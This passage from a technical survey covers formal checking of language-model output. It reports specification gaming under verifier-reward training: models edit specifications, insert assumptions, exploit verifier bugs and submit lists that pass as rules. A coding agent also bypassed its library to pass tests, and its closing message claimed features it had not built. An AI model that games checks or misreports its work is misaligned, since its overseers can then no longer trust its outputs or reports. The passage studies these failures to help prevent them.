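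To find out whether success extends beyond the training requirements, they test the finished system on new ones drawn independently from the same population. This is easy to adapt to formal constraints, because a full check gives an exact verdict on each one. If a candidate violates a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the population, it passes $n$ independently drawn constraints with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is just under 5% for $\varepsilon = 5\%$ and $n = 59$. Passing 59 new constraints is therefore good evidence that a candidate violates at most 5% of the population.

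That falls short of premise 3, since the one in twenty may include the constraint that matters most. The evidence also stops being valid once somebody uses it for repairs. If the candidate fails a held-back constraint and the tool returns the counterexample to the language model, the designers need new constraints to judge the next version.

Choosing the population of requirements is a harder problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen population, and that many near-duplicate requirements may leave important aspects of the task unspecified. They suggest that an AI agent could generate the requirements, but it might share the blind spots of the system under test. If the designers of the message queue drew 59 variations on the rule about labels, a candidate could pass them all and still lose every message.

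## Specification gaming when passing the check is rewarded

Nobody had trained GPT-5.5 on Cunha's message queue, yet it found a design that passed the check by removing the Sensitive label. Developers now often train language models on a checker's verdicts, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The language model writes several drafts for each task, the checker scores them, and the training program adjusts the language model to make high-scoring drafts more likely. This rewards any draft the checker accepts, including those that don't do the job.

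### Three ways to pass without doing the task

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behavior that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. It was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it turned the block upside down instead of stacking it. A fuller specification would also require the red block to be the right way up and in line with the blue one, but a designer can easily forget one of these conditions.

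A simulated robot that was meant to walk exploited a bug in its simulator and slid along the ground. A system that acts in the real world might instead tamper with its stored reward, which is a related but separate problem. The same distinctions matter when a formal checker evaluates a language model's drafts. The model can exploit a weak specification, edit the specification, or exploit a bug in the checker.

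Language models often edit the specification they are given when nothing prevents it. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems by Scaling Up* (2026) describes models that write proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. Their most frequent cheat was to change the specification. One model deleted the keyword that introduces the postconditions, which turned them into preconditions and left nothing to prove. Others inserted a statement telling Verus to assume what they had to prove. To catch these cheats, a program compares each function's specification before and after the model's work, looks for added assumptions, and discards any draft that fails. According to the paper, without this filter the model cheats more and more as training continues.

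A check against tampering with a specification has to cover everything that gives the specification its meaning. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to prove theorems in the proof assistant Lean, and its pass rate rose sharply around the 80th training step. Their check confirmed that the theorem's wording was unchanged, but the model could still edit the definitions and commands around it. Of its proofs for 1,024 training problems, 999 passed this check and only 286 passed a repaired one. The researchers went back to step 80 and trained with the repaired check, and after 16 more steps 499 proofs passed it. The loophole had therefore inflated the pass rate and also held back the model's real progress at proving theorems.

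Models can also learn during training to exploit bugs in the checker, though these are rarer. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a bug in older versions of Lean that let one command report success although no theorem had gone through the usual check. At least three proofs claimed for the language model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, which Lean's developers have since fixed. In the Verus experiments, the language model put an endless loop before the end of a program, and Verus then accepted everything after the loop as proved. Verus now requires evidence that every loop ends. This case is harder to classify, because a program that never finishes also never returns a wrong answer, so the fault could equally lie in a specification that didn't require an answer.

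*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives honest proofs higher rewards than proofs that alter the specification or assume what they should establish. A complete proof of the original specification scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof between 0 and 1. A proof of an altered specification scores between −1 and 0. A proof that assumes what it should establish scores −2 or less, which is worse than submitting nothing. Under this scheme, the success rate on unseen Dafny tasks that required the language model to write both the code and the proof rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. The audit compares the submitted specification with the one supplied, but does not check whether the supplied one is adequate.

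If the checker is correct and the LLM cannot change the specification, the LLM can game the check only by exploiting a weak specification. Constraints that guarantee the intended goal prevent this. If the constraints are insufficient, training that rewards passing changes $q$, the probability of each draft, and may make an unlikely worst case the usual result.

### Why hard tasks favor loopholes

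Suppose a language model writes 1,000 drafts for an easy task. Of these, 600 do what the designers intended, 10 pass through a loophole, and the rest fail. Loopholes account for 10 of the 610 passes, or 1.6%. On a hard task, the same model might write 10 drafts that work as intended and 50 that use a loophole, so loopholes account for 50 of the 60 passes, or 83%. Even if only 10 drafts had used a loophole, they would make up half the passes, because so few drafts work as intended.

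Allowing more attempts makes a loophole more likely. A single draft for the hard task has a 5% chance of being an accepted loophole. If the drafts are independent, a loop that generates up to 50 drafts and stops at the first one that passes returns a loophole about 80% of the time.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the general formula. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a draft is correct, $\epsilon$ the probability that the check accepts an incorrect one, and $\rho$ the overall pass rate. The share of passes that are false is then

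$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\rho}.$$

For the hard task, $\alpha$ is 0.01, $\epsilon$ is 50/990 and $\rho$ is 0.06, which again gives 83%. In the paper, human experts also re-marked mathematical answers that an automatic check had accepted. The more attempts a problem had needed before anything passed, the more often the accepted answer was wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reported the same pattern with earlier language models. Easy tasks were solved within a few attempts, and the tasks that remained produced more false passes.

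Training adds a second effect, because the check gives an intended draft and a loophole the same reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when loopholes gain ground. Let $h$ be the share of passing drafts that use a loophole, and sort all drafts into intended ($G$), loophole ($H$) and failing ($N$). For each kind, let $s$ be the direction in which a small adjustment of the language model's parameters raises the logarithm of that kind's probability fastest. In an idealized form of training, $h$ grows if and only if

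$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) \;+\; h\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 \;>\; 0.$$

The first term is positive when the adjustments that favor intended drafts over failures also favor loopholes over intended drafts. The second term is never negative and increases with $h$, so it favors loopholes more when they are already common.

In the simplest case, the language model's only parameters are one score for each of the three kinds of draft. The first term is −1 and the squared length is 2, so the condition becomes $h > \tfrac12$. Training favors whichever way of passing is already easier to find. The share of loopholes shrinks from 1.6% on the easy task and grows from 83% on the hard one. A real language model uses the same parameters for every task, so a trick it learns on hard tasks can also spread to easier ones.

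Moya and colleagues also prove that the training record cannot reveal the problem, because the tasks, drafts and verdicts it contains would be the same whether the accepted drafts were right or wrong. Somebody has to audit a sample of accepted drafts by other means. In their experiment with a language model, the reward rose while correctness fell, and a correction based on such audits reversed the trend.

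Models also look for existing solutions when tasks are hard. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models unseen software problems in an environment where no solution could leak. Nearly every model still tried to find one, for instance by searching the project's history for the official fix or the disk for a newer copy of the code. These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. The check was a test suite, but the same incentive applies when the check is a proof.

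### Training a language model on Dafny's verdicts

The clearest case with a formal verifier comes from Max Tan's MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026). Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open language model, on 618 programming problems translated into Dafny and used another 265 for validation. Each problem had a plain-language description, a formal contract, an empty method for the language model to fill in, and sometimes a few helper functions.

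A program received a reward of 1 if it compiled and verified, 0.1 if it compiled but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Tan also used an automatic comparison to detect drafts that changed the preconditions or postconditions, and a filter to detect drafts with statements that switch verification off. Both kinds of draft received a reward of 0. The training program compared each draft with seven others for the same problem and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

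The average validation reward rose from 0.022 to 0.581 after 430 steps. By step 500 it had fallen to 0.539, while the average reward on the training problems had reached 0.752. The thesis reports the rise as 2.2% to 58.1%, but these figures are average rewards, not pass rates. Since a program that compiles but fails verification earns 0.1, between 53% and 58% of the validation programs must have verified at the peak.

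Tan then read some of the programs and found two patterns. In a problem called Cowbell Packing, the only postcondition was that the result must be at least 0, and the language model's program passed verification by returning 0 for every input. In another problem, about the area of a farm, the contract required the result to equal the value of a helper function. The prompt included that function, which computed the answer, $ab - a - b + 1$, and the program called it.

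Tan calls both patterns "specification hacking", but they are different kinds of failure. The cowbell program is wrong, and a user who relied on its proof would be misled. The farm program returns the right area for every valid input, so its contract is sufficient for anyone who just wants a working program. It fails only for Tan's purpose, which was to train a language model to work out algorithms for itself. The partial credit of 0.1 had a similar but milder effect, since it encouraged standard templates that compile whether or not they verify.

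The diagnosis is based on outputs from five validation problems, which the training software had logged at each checkpoint. Tan describes the inspection as diagnostic, not exhaustive. Most of the verified programs were also very short, and the outputs for each of the five problems settled early on a nearly fixed text, both of which suggest gaming. This is good evidence that gaming occurred, but it doesn't show how much of the 58.1% came from it.

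To remove weak contracts, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 grade every Dafny task in a larger collection on how faithful its specification was to the description, how much of the solution the specification gave away, and how difficult the task was. The filter kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. It kept only 196 of the 677 that came from the same source as the original problems, though it may have dropped some of the other 481 only because they were too easy.

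Rewards on the filtered tasks were much lower. The average on unseen tasks rose from 0.003 to 0.247 by step 120, then fell to 0.097 by the end of the run. Lower rewards than before would be expected if loopholes had supplied much of the earlier reward. But the filter had also removed easy tasks, and Tan had changed the required answer format, so the size of the difference doesn't measure the amount of gaming. The lower rewards also made training harder, because when all the drafts for a task fail, none scores above the average and the language model learns nothing from that task. Loopholes had steadily supplied successes, and without them rewards were much rarer, though a more reliable sign of real success.

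In a last experiment, Tan gave the language model the verifier's error messages and allowed it up to four attempts at each task. The share of unseen tasks solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% before training to 31.1% at the end. This 31.1% is not directly comparable to the earlier 9.7%, although the thesis's abstract compares them, because the 9.7% is an average reward for single attempts by the 7-billion-parameter model and the later run used a different model with 30 billion parameters.

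The language model also learned little about repair. Training improved its first drafts, but the rest of the generate, check and repair loop contributed almost nothing. In the logged validation runs, 87 of the 90 successes came at the first attempt. In the training logs, the edits later shrank to nothing or almost nothing in more than half of the runs that began with a failure.

Tan's contracts at least came from outside the language model, whereas a model that also writes the contract can make it trivial. *SpecRL* (2026), a method for training language models to write specifications, gives no reward for "ensures true", because a trivial specification that verifies could otherwise outscore a meaningful one that doesn't. Contracts can be trivial even without such training. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) found that Dafny accepted 99.1% of one such system's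 programs on a standard set of tasks, but only 5.3% of the accepted programs had any postcondition.

### Lists in place of rules

Tan did not run a version of the experiment in which only the check was improved. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison using logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model must propose a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual check applies the rule to the trains in the puzzle and accepts it if it gives the right direction for every train.

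An answer that lists the eastbound trains by name also passes. To detect such lists, the researchers ran each answer again on a copy of the puzzle in which every train and car had a new name but the same color and other properties. A list fails on the copy because it uses names that no longer exist, while a real rule still works. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed on the original and failed on the copy.

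Each language model received 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. GPT-5 produced 4 shortcuts, GPT-5 mini produced 83 at its highest reasoning effort setting, GPT-5 nano produced 368, and the open model Olmo 3.1 32B produced 13. These counts, together with the number of puzzles each model really solved, give the share of its accepted answers that were shortcuts.

| Language model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard |
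|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0% | under 1% | 11% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0% | 17% | 83% | 96% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 1% | 1% | 10% | 58% |

The pattern fits the selection arithmetic closely. GPT-5 nano really solved 99% of the basic puzzles but only 3% of the hard ones, so almost everything that passed on the hard tier was a list. GPT-5 really solved half of the hard puzzles and hardly ever submitted a list. Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased its real solutions on the hard tier from 8% to 44%, and its shortcuts across all tiers from 0 to 83.

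Helff and colleagues say that shortcuts are specific to language models trained with RLVR. None of the models they classed as trained without it, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral family, produced any. But OpenAI's training methods are partly presumed, and two Olmo models known to have been trained with RLVR produced no shortcuts either. One of them, Olmo 3 32B, had the same setup as Olmo 3.1 but less training. RLVR evidently can lead to shortcuts but does not always do so.

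The controlled experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps each, one rewarded by the usual check and the other by the check on renamed puzzles. In the first run, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Then the reward kept climbing while the score leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. Only the check differed between the runs, so the weakness of the usual check caused the gap, at least for a model of this size on this kind of puzzle.

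Some of the lists were written to look like general rules. In one answer, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has this car, or this one, or this one, with every car given by name. Helff and colleagues suspect that training encourages language models to conceal their exploits. A simpler explanation is that the model was asked for a rule, and joining the names with "or" is the easiest way to write a list as one.

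The repair worked because the researchers knew which loophole they were closing. Renaming exposes answers that depend on names, but it would not expose one that effectively lists the eastbound trains by describing the exact colors and lengths of each train's cars.

### Tests that a coding agent can run

A language model can also work toward a check not used in its training, because it can run the check while it works. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) studied this in *Building to the Test*, using GitHub Copilot's command-line agent with either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. The check was a suite of 222 browser tests, not a proof. The agents had to rebuild an existing data table, written for one web framework, as a reusable library for another. A library does nothing until an application uses it, so the tests ran on a small demonstration page that was supposed to call the library.

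Each of the two agents did the task nine times, three times without the tests and six times with permission to run them. Running the tests showed the agents each test's name and whether it passed, but not its code. Without the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. With the tests available, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222. The agent in the twelfth run never ran the tests, and its library passed 161.

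The researchers then inspected four features of each library: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In 7 of the 12 runs, the demonstration page had its own code for at least one of these features, and the library's version was missing or never used. This happened in two of six runs with Claude and five of six with GPT-5.5. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single 1,758-line file and no library, but its closing message still listed sorting, selection and resizing among the features implemented.

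To confirm the findings, the researchers replaced parts of the libraries with code that does nothing. When they disabled resizing in one of GPT-5.5's libraries, all 29 resize tests still passed, because the page never called that code. The same change to one of Claude's properly connected libraries made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

The instructions had asked for reusable building blocks, and half of the runs with tests also included a warning to treat the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". The warning may have helped Claude, which delivered a properly connected library in all three of its runs with the warning. GPT-5.5 bypassed its library in both of the warned runs where it used the tests. The study had 18 runs on one task, which is enough to show that this can happen with current agents, but not how often it does.

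Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and a correct library passes all 222. In the terms used for constraint sets, passing the tests was necessary but not sufficient. The tests didn't check where the code was, so the agents passed them without achieving the purpose of the task. A proof that the page behaves exactly like the original table wouldn't have checked the code's location either.

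The experiment with disabled code suggests that specification gaming could be narrowed by requiring at least one test to fail when each part of the library is switched off. Dolog and colleagues applied the same idea by trusting a property only after it had failed on a deliberately broken system model. All the unused library code in the study would have violated this constraint. But an agent could meet it by sending a single trivial step through the library. A stricter version that required more failures would need a threshold, because even with Claude's sound library, 17 of the 29 resize tests still passed when the resizing code was switched off.

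## Combining hard constraints with a scored objective

A reward for passing the check treats all passing candidates alike. Designers can instead reserve constraints for what must never fail and rank the candidates that pass by a score. The task is then to find

$$\hat m \in \arg\max_{m \in \mathrm{Sat}(C)} \hat J(m),$$

where $\hat J$ is a written estimate of the objective $J$. The check guarantees that $\hat m$ meets $C$. It guarantees nothing about $J$ beyond the lowest level in $\mathrm{Sat}(C)$.

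How much more the designers get depends on the estimate. Suppose that $\hat J$ and $J$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every system model in $\mathrm{Sat}(C)$, and let $m^*$ be the best of them. Then

$$J(\hat m) \ge \hat J(\hat m) - \varepsilon \ge \hat J(m^*) - \varepsilon \ge J(m^*) - 2\varepsilon.$$

The estimate only has to be accurate inside $\mathrm{Sat}(C)$, so a constraint can help by excluding candidates that the score overrates, as "never both green" did at the pedestrian crossing. The score can also make a constraint unnecessary. An engineer who ranks the designs that meet "never both green" and "red at most 60 seconds" by crossings per hour gets the best of them without specifying a minimum green time.

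### Synthesis with quantitative objectives

This approach is older than language models. Bloem, Chatterjee and colleagues (2009), in *Better Quality in Synthesis through Quantitative Objectives*, extended reactive synthesis from finding a controller that meets a specification to finding the best such controller. One of their examples is an arbiter, which decides when a client may use a shared resource. Every request $r$ must receive a grant $g$ at once or in the next step:

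$$\Box(r \rightarrow g \vee \bigcirc g),$$

where $\bigcirc$ means "in the next step". An arbiter that grants access at every step, whether or not anybody asks, meets this specification. So does one that grants access only when a request arrives. To separate them, the designers can award one point for every step except those with an unnecessary grant, and take the long-run average under the worst possible input. If no requests ever come, the always-on arbiter scores 0 and the on-request arbiter scores 1.

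The choice of score determines which arbiter wins. If the score subtracts a point for every grant, necessary or not, both arbiters score 0 when requests come at every step. An arbiter that delays each grant as long as the specification allows then wins with a score of ½, because one grant can answer two requests.

A constraint forbidding a second grant before a new request could also exclude the always-on arbiter. Bloem and colleagues object that such constraints are easy to forget, hard to get right and more restrictive than necessary. Their algorithm computes the score over all inputs, so a statement like "this arbiter scores at least 0.9" is proved, and only the match between the score and what the designers want remains unproved. A score doesn't repair a faulty specification, though. In their later paper on assumptions, Bloem and colleagues note that quantitative synthesis does not directly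 address controllers that make their assumptions false.

The combination works best when both parts are easy to state. *Formal Verification: The Ultimate Fitness Function*, a blog post by a developer of CryptOpt, describes such a case. CryptOpt makes random changes to low-level cryptographic code, times each variant on real hardware and keeps the fastest. A verified checker then proves that it computes the same mathematical function as the original program. The constraint covers nearly everything that users mean by "correct", and the score is measured speed. The post suggests that a language model could propose the variants, since the checker would reject any wrong ones.

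### SEVerA: proof first, then learning

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, apply the idea to programs that themselves call language models or smaller neural networks. The outputs of such networks are hard to predict, and training changes them. The task is to find a program $f$ that solves

$$\max_f \sum_{(x,y) \in D} R(x, y, f(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi(x) \rightarrow \Psi(x, f(x)) \ \text{ for every input } x,$$

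where $R$ is the reward, $D$ is a set of training examples, and $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ are a precondition and a postcondition. The constraint covers every input, while the reward covers only the examples in $D$. SEVerA works in four stages.

1. **Ideation.** A language model called the planner wraps each network call in a contract. The wrapper draws up to five outputs and returns the first that meets the contract. If all five fail, it runs a fallback, an ordinary program that Dafny has already proved to meet the contract.
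2. **Search.** The planner writes a program that combines the wrapped calls with library functions.
3. **Verification.** Dafny tries to prove that the program meets the hard constraints, using only the contracts of its parts. If the proof fails, the planner receives the unproved paths and tries again.
4. **Learning.** Training adjusts the networks' parameters to raise the reward. The contracts hold for all parameter values, so training cannot invalidate the proof.

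SEVerA also runs its best program on the training examples and shows the planner where the reward was low. When the search budget runs out, it returns the verified program with the highest reward.

In one example, SEVerA has to recover an unknown function, $\sqrt{1.23\,x}$ for positive $x$, from noisy data. The constraint is that $f(x)$ must be at least $x^{0.8}$ for $x$ between 0 and 1 and at least $\sqrt{x}$ above that. The planner's first program was a straight line, $ax + b$, with $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. Dafny rejected it because both parameters could be 0. The next program was $a x^d$, with wrappers that keep $a$ between 1 and 1.5 and $d$ between 0.5 and 0.8. Every choice of parameters in those ranges meets the constraint, so the proof succeeded. Training then produced $a = 1.11$ and $d = 0.503$, which is almost exactly the true function. The values $a = 1.5$ and $d = 0.8$ also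 meet the constraint, and only the reward rules them out, though at $x = 4$ they give 4.5 when the right answer is 2.2.

The main experiments cover three other kinds of task. In the Dafny tasks, the program adds hints that help a proof succeed and must not change the code it annotates. In the customer-service tasks, each action must comply with company policy, and success means resolving the request. In the mathematics tasks, each answer must be a well-formed expression. The table gives success rates, with constraint violation rates in parentheses.

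| Task | Language model alone | Specialized tool | SEVerA without constraints | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny hints, HumanEvalDafny | 73.7% (8.1%) | 86.9% (4.0%) | 84.8% (5.1%) | 97.0% (0%) |
| Dafny hints, DafnyBench | 68.7% (10.3%) | 81.6% (8.2%) | 79.2% (7.9%) | 89.1% (0%) |
| Customer service, retail | 11.3% (76.3%) | 42.2% (0%) | 49.4% (10.3%) | 53.6% (0%) |
| Customer service, airline | 13.2% (68.4%) | 39.4% (0%) | 44.7% (25.5%) | 52.6% (0%) |
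| School mathematics | 38.3% (10.6%) | 44.7% (2.1%) | not tested | 66.0% (0%) |

SEVerA also found verified programs for 33 of 35 function-recovery problems. Two rival systems broke the constraints on about 63% and 31–34% of them.

SEVerA's zero violations follow from the proofs, provided that the user's axioms and library contracts are correct and that the translation from Dafny to Python is sound. The success rates are weaker evidence. SEVerA succeeded in 20 of the 38 airline conversations, and its unconstrained version succeeded in 17. In customer service, the unconstrained version also did not give the planner the policy, so the comparison mixes the effect of knowing the rules with the effect of enforcing them. The learning stage ran only on the mathematics and function-recovery tasks, and it raised the mathematics score from 53.2% to 66.0%, or from 25 to 31 of 47 problems.

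Banerjee and colleagues also tested the hard constraints alone, using a program that always takes its fallback. Such a program never violates a constraint, but it succeeded on only 5.2% of the retail tasks, 5.4% of the airline tasks and none of the mathematics problems. The constraint sets are therefore far from sufficient, and the useful behavior comes from the planner and the reward. Banerjee and colleagues prove that wrapping a network never lowers its reward, but only if the reward ranks every compliant output above every violating one. Without that condition, a constraint can lower the reward, as "never both green" does at the crossing.

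### Deriving constraints from labelled examples

SEVerA starts with constraints and searches for a program, whereas *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts with outputs labelled as successes or failures and searches for a small set of Python checks that accepts the successes and rejects the failures.

A language model writes a few initial sets of checks. At each of 20 steps, the tool picks one set to revise, favoring sets that predict well, contain few checks and have rarely been visited by the search. It gives a second prompt, the critic, up to ten outputs that the set wrongly accepted and up to ten that it wrongly rejected. The critic diagnoses loopholes and excessive restrictions, and the language model then writes up to three revised sets.

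GPT-4.1 produced the outputs on four benchmarks. Five other language models each ran the search, and every final set had one to six checks. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report F1 scores, which combine the share of accepted outputs that are right with the share of right outputs that are accepted. They then applied the same checks to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table shows results for the best set on each benchmark.

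| Benchmark | Model that wrote the checks | F1 before search | F1 after search | F1 on Gemini's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | GPT-5.4 | 38.8 | 80.1 | 74.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPT-5.4 | 47.4 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
| ComplexFuncBench (calling software tools) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.6 | 96.4 | 74.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.4 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

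These sets carried over fairly well, but others did not. GPT-5.4's checks for ComplexFuncBench scored 85.1 on GPT-4.1's outputs but 49.7 on Gemini's, which was no better than before the search. Some of the improvements are also less impressive than they look. GPT-5.4 mini's IFBench score rose from 25.7 to 39.5 after its search. The figures fit a version of F1 that averages the scores for right and wrong outputs, and on that version, accepting every IFBench output would score exactly 25.7 and rejecting every one would score exactly 39.5.

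The main scores come from the same labelled outputs that guided the search and are the best of 27 settings tried for each model and benchmark. The Gemini test used answers from a different model to the same questions. When GPT-4.1 could call the checks as tools, its accuracy rose by 1.6 to 6.6 percentage points on three benchmarks and by 17 points on IFBench, again on questions used in the search.

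Even perfect agreement on the labelled outputs wouldn't show that the checks are sufficient, because a sample contains only what one language model happened to write. If one draft in 1,000 uses a particular loophole, a sample of 300 drafts misses it about 74% of the time. Some learned checks also detect signs of success rather than success itself. The best AIME set rejects any solution that contains the word "try" twelve times or more, and a check in the LiveCodeBench set looks for code with remarks such as "probably" or "maybe". Removing "maybe" doesn't correct a program, though hesitant answers may well be wrong more often. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest using the checks as a training reward, which would teach a language model to avoid such words.

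### Where a high score leads

Ranking by score likewise tends to favor models that sacrifice whatever the constraints omit. Suppose the engineer at the crossing requires only that the lights are never both green and that every request eventually gets a green light, and then maximizes crossings per hour. Suppose also that the designers would give up one crossing per hour to shorten the longest red light by one second. Their real objective is then crossings per hour minus the length of the longest red light in seconds.

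| Vehicle green | Pedestrian green | Score (crossings per hour) | Real objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 s | 12 s | 900 | 880 |
| 40 s | 22 s | 1,045 | 1,005 |
| 60 s | 32 s | 1,096 | 1,036 |
| 120 s | 62 s | 1,147 | 1,027 |
| 600 s | 302 s | 1,189 | 589 |
| 3,600 s | 1,802 s | 1,198 | −2,402 |

Longer cycles always score higher because the lights spend less time changing. The real objective also rises at first, peaking at about 1,041 with 79 seconds of green for vehicles. It then falls sharply while the score keeps rising slowly and every design still passes the check. This loss has no bound unless red time is limited. With a limit of 60 seconds, the highest-scoring design runs exactly at the limit and falls only 5 points short of the best possible design on the real objective.

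Bloem and colleagues describe the same effect for the arbiter. If every request must *eventually* receive a grant and the score rewards few grants, an arbiter that grants access every $k$ steps scores $1 - 1/k$. A longer wait always scores higher, so no finite arbiter is best. They recommend penalizing only unnecessary grants.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains geometrically why optimizing a proxy reward can lower the true reward. The possible policies form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, and the proxy reward increases steadily in one direction across it. Training moves in that direction until it reaches a face, then continues along the face. Each time it changes direction, the true reward may start to fall. The paper proposes stopping early, but knowing when to stop requires knowing how far the proxy's direction can differ from the true one. Hard constraints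 add faces to the polytope, which block the optimizer's route to a bad design only if they are in the right place.

This can happen without training the language model. In best-of-$n$ selection, the model writes $n$ drafts and the tool keeps the one with the highest score. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), the true reward inevitably rises and then declines for a broad class of such methods.

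### Settling for a good enough score

If the trouble comes from maximizing, designers could stop at a score that is good enough, which is Simon's satisficing. Jessica Taylor's *quantilization* makes this precise. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, describes the method: rank the options from some base distribution by score, then pick at random from the top fraction $\delta$. In a generate, check and repair loop, the base distribution could be the language model's drafts that pass the check. If a draft $m$ makes up a share $q_C(m)$ of these, a quantilizer picks it with probability at most

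$$\frac{q_C(m)}{\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, a rare and disastrous design is at most ten times as likely as in a random draft, whereas choosing the highest-scoring design can make the disastrous one certain.

Suppose a language model writes 1,000 passing designs for the crossing. Vehicles get 20 seconds of green in 900 of them, 40 seconds in 75, 60 seconds in 20, and an extreme time in the other 5. Pedestrian green times match those in the table above. The results depend on how extreme the five extreme times are.

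| Way of choosing | Average real objective if the extreme is 10 minutes | If the extreme is 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| Random draft | 891 | 876 |
| Random draft from the top 10% | 990 | 841 |
| Highest score | 589 | −2,402 |
| Highest score, with red at most 60 s | 1,036 | 1,036 |

In this example, accepting the first draft that passes and scores at least 1,000 is equivalent to quantilizing, because exactly 100 drafts reach that score. Quantilizing beats maximizing in both columns, but in the second it does worse than taking a draft at random. Adding the missing constraint beats both, if somebody thinks of it. If the score were right and waits didn't matter, quantilizing would give up about 127 of the 1,189 crossings per hour that the ten-minute design delivers.

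*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) shows when quantilization has a guarantee. If the score never underrates a design and the average hidden loss over the base distribution is at most $k$, the quantilizer's expected true value is at least its expected score minus $k/\delta$. In the ten-minute case, $k$ is about 25 and the guaranteed value is about 810, compared with the actual 990. If there is no limit on how much the score can underrate a design, the guarantee disappears, because the base distribution's good average may come from a few excellent designs with low scores, which a quantilizer never picks.

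Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. In one, a car had to reach a goal but earned reward for moving right. On all three tasks, the quantilizers achieved more of the true objective than agents that maximized the proxy. One strict quantilizer, which used the top 1%, also clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations on a hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines on these tasks is therefore too strong.

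A gentler version picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests this on neural networks that control robots, with 75 candidates per choice. Moderately soft selection did about 8 to 9 points better than no selection, but very soft selection lost most of that gain. No single setting was best for both safety and task success under every kind of scoring error. Safety was one of the scores here, but where a checker can decide whether a candidate is safe, a hard constraint would remove the unsafe ones before ranking.

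*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more pessimistic about limiting optimization in general. It expects a significant loss of performance, because the limit restricts an agent everywhere and not just where the score is wrong, and it does not expect the benefits to justify that loss. *Aspiration-Based, Non-Maximizing AI Agent Designs* objects that quantilization still relies on a proxy utility function, and proposes designs without one. The performance loss may be acceptable for a system model that designers choose once. Repeated choices are riskier, because three independent choices with $\delta = 0.1$ can make a bad combination 1,000 times as likely.

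*Embedded Agency* compares quantilization to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trustworthy heap would come from. A language model's drafts only partly meet that need. Quantilization's bound on bad outcomes assumes a fixed base distribution, but SEVerA's planner is shown where its programs scored badly and writes new ones, which shifts the distribution toward high scores before any selection takes place. The original drafts may also be bad too often for the bound to help. GPT-5.5 removed the Sensitive label from Cunha's dead messages in two of three runs. If that rate is typical, ten times the base rate is more than 100%, so a limit set there rules out nothing.

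## From a verified system model to the system in the world

The designers want a system that works, but checks and scores both evaluate a system model. Concluding from their results that the real system works relies on Premise 4, that the system model matches the real system.

Let $M$ be a system model, let $E$ be the assumptions about its environment, and let $L(M,E)$ be the set of runs that they allow together. A full check proves that every run in this set satisfies a constraint $\varphi$. A run of the real system is a series of physical events, but somebody can describe it in the terms of the system model. Write $\alpha(w)$ for that description of a real run $w$. The proof carries over if

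$$\alpha(w) \in L(M,E) \quad \text{for every real run } w.$$

Even then, the proof shows only that the description of each real run satisfies $\varphi$. So the real system can fail to do what its designers want if it does something that $M$ rules out, runs in an environment that $E$ rules out, or differs from its description in some way that matters.

### Three gaps

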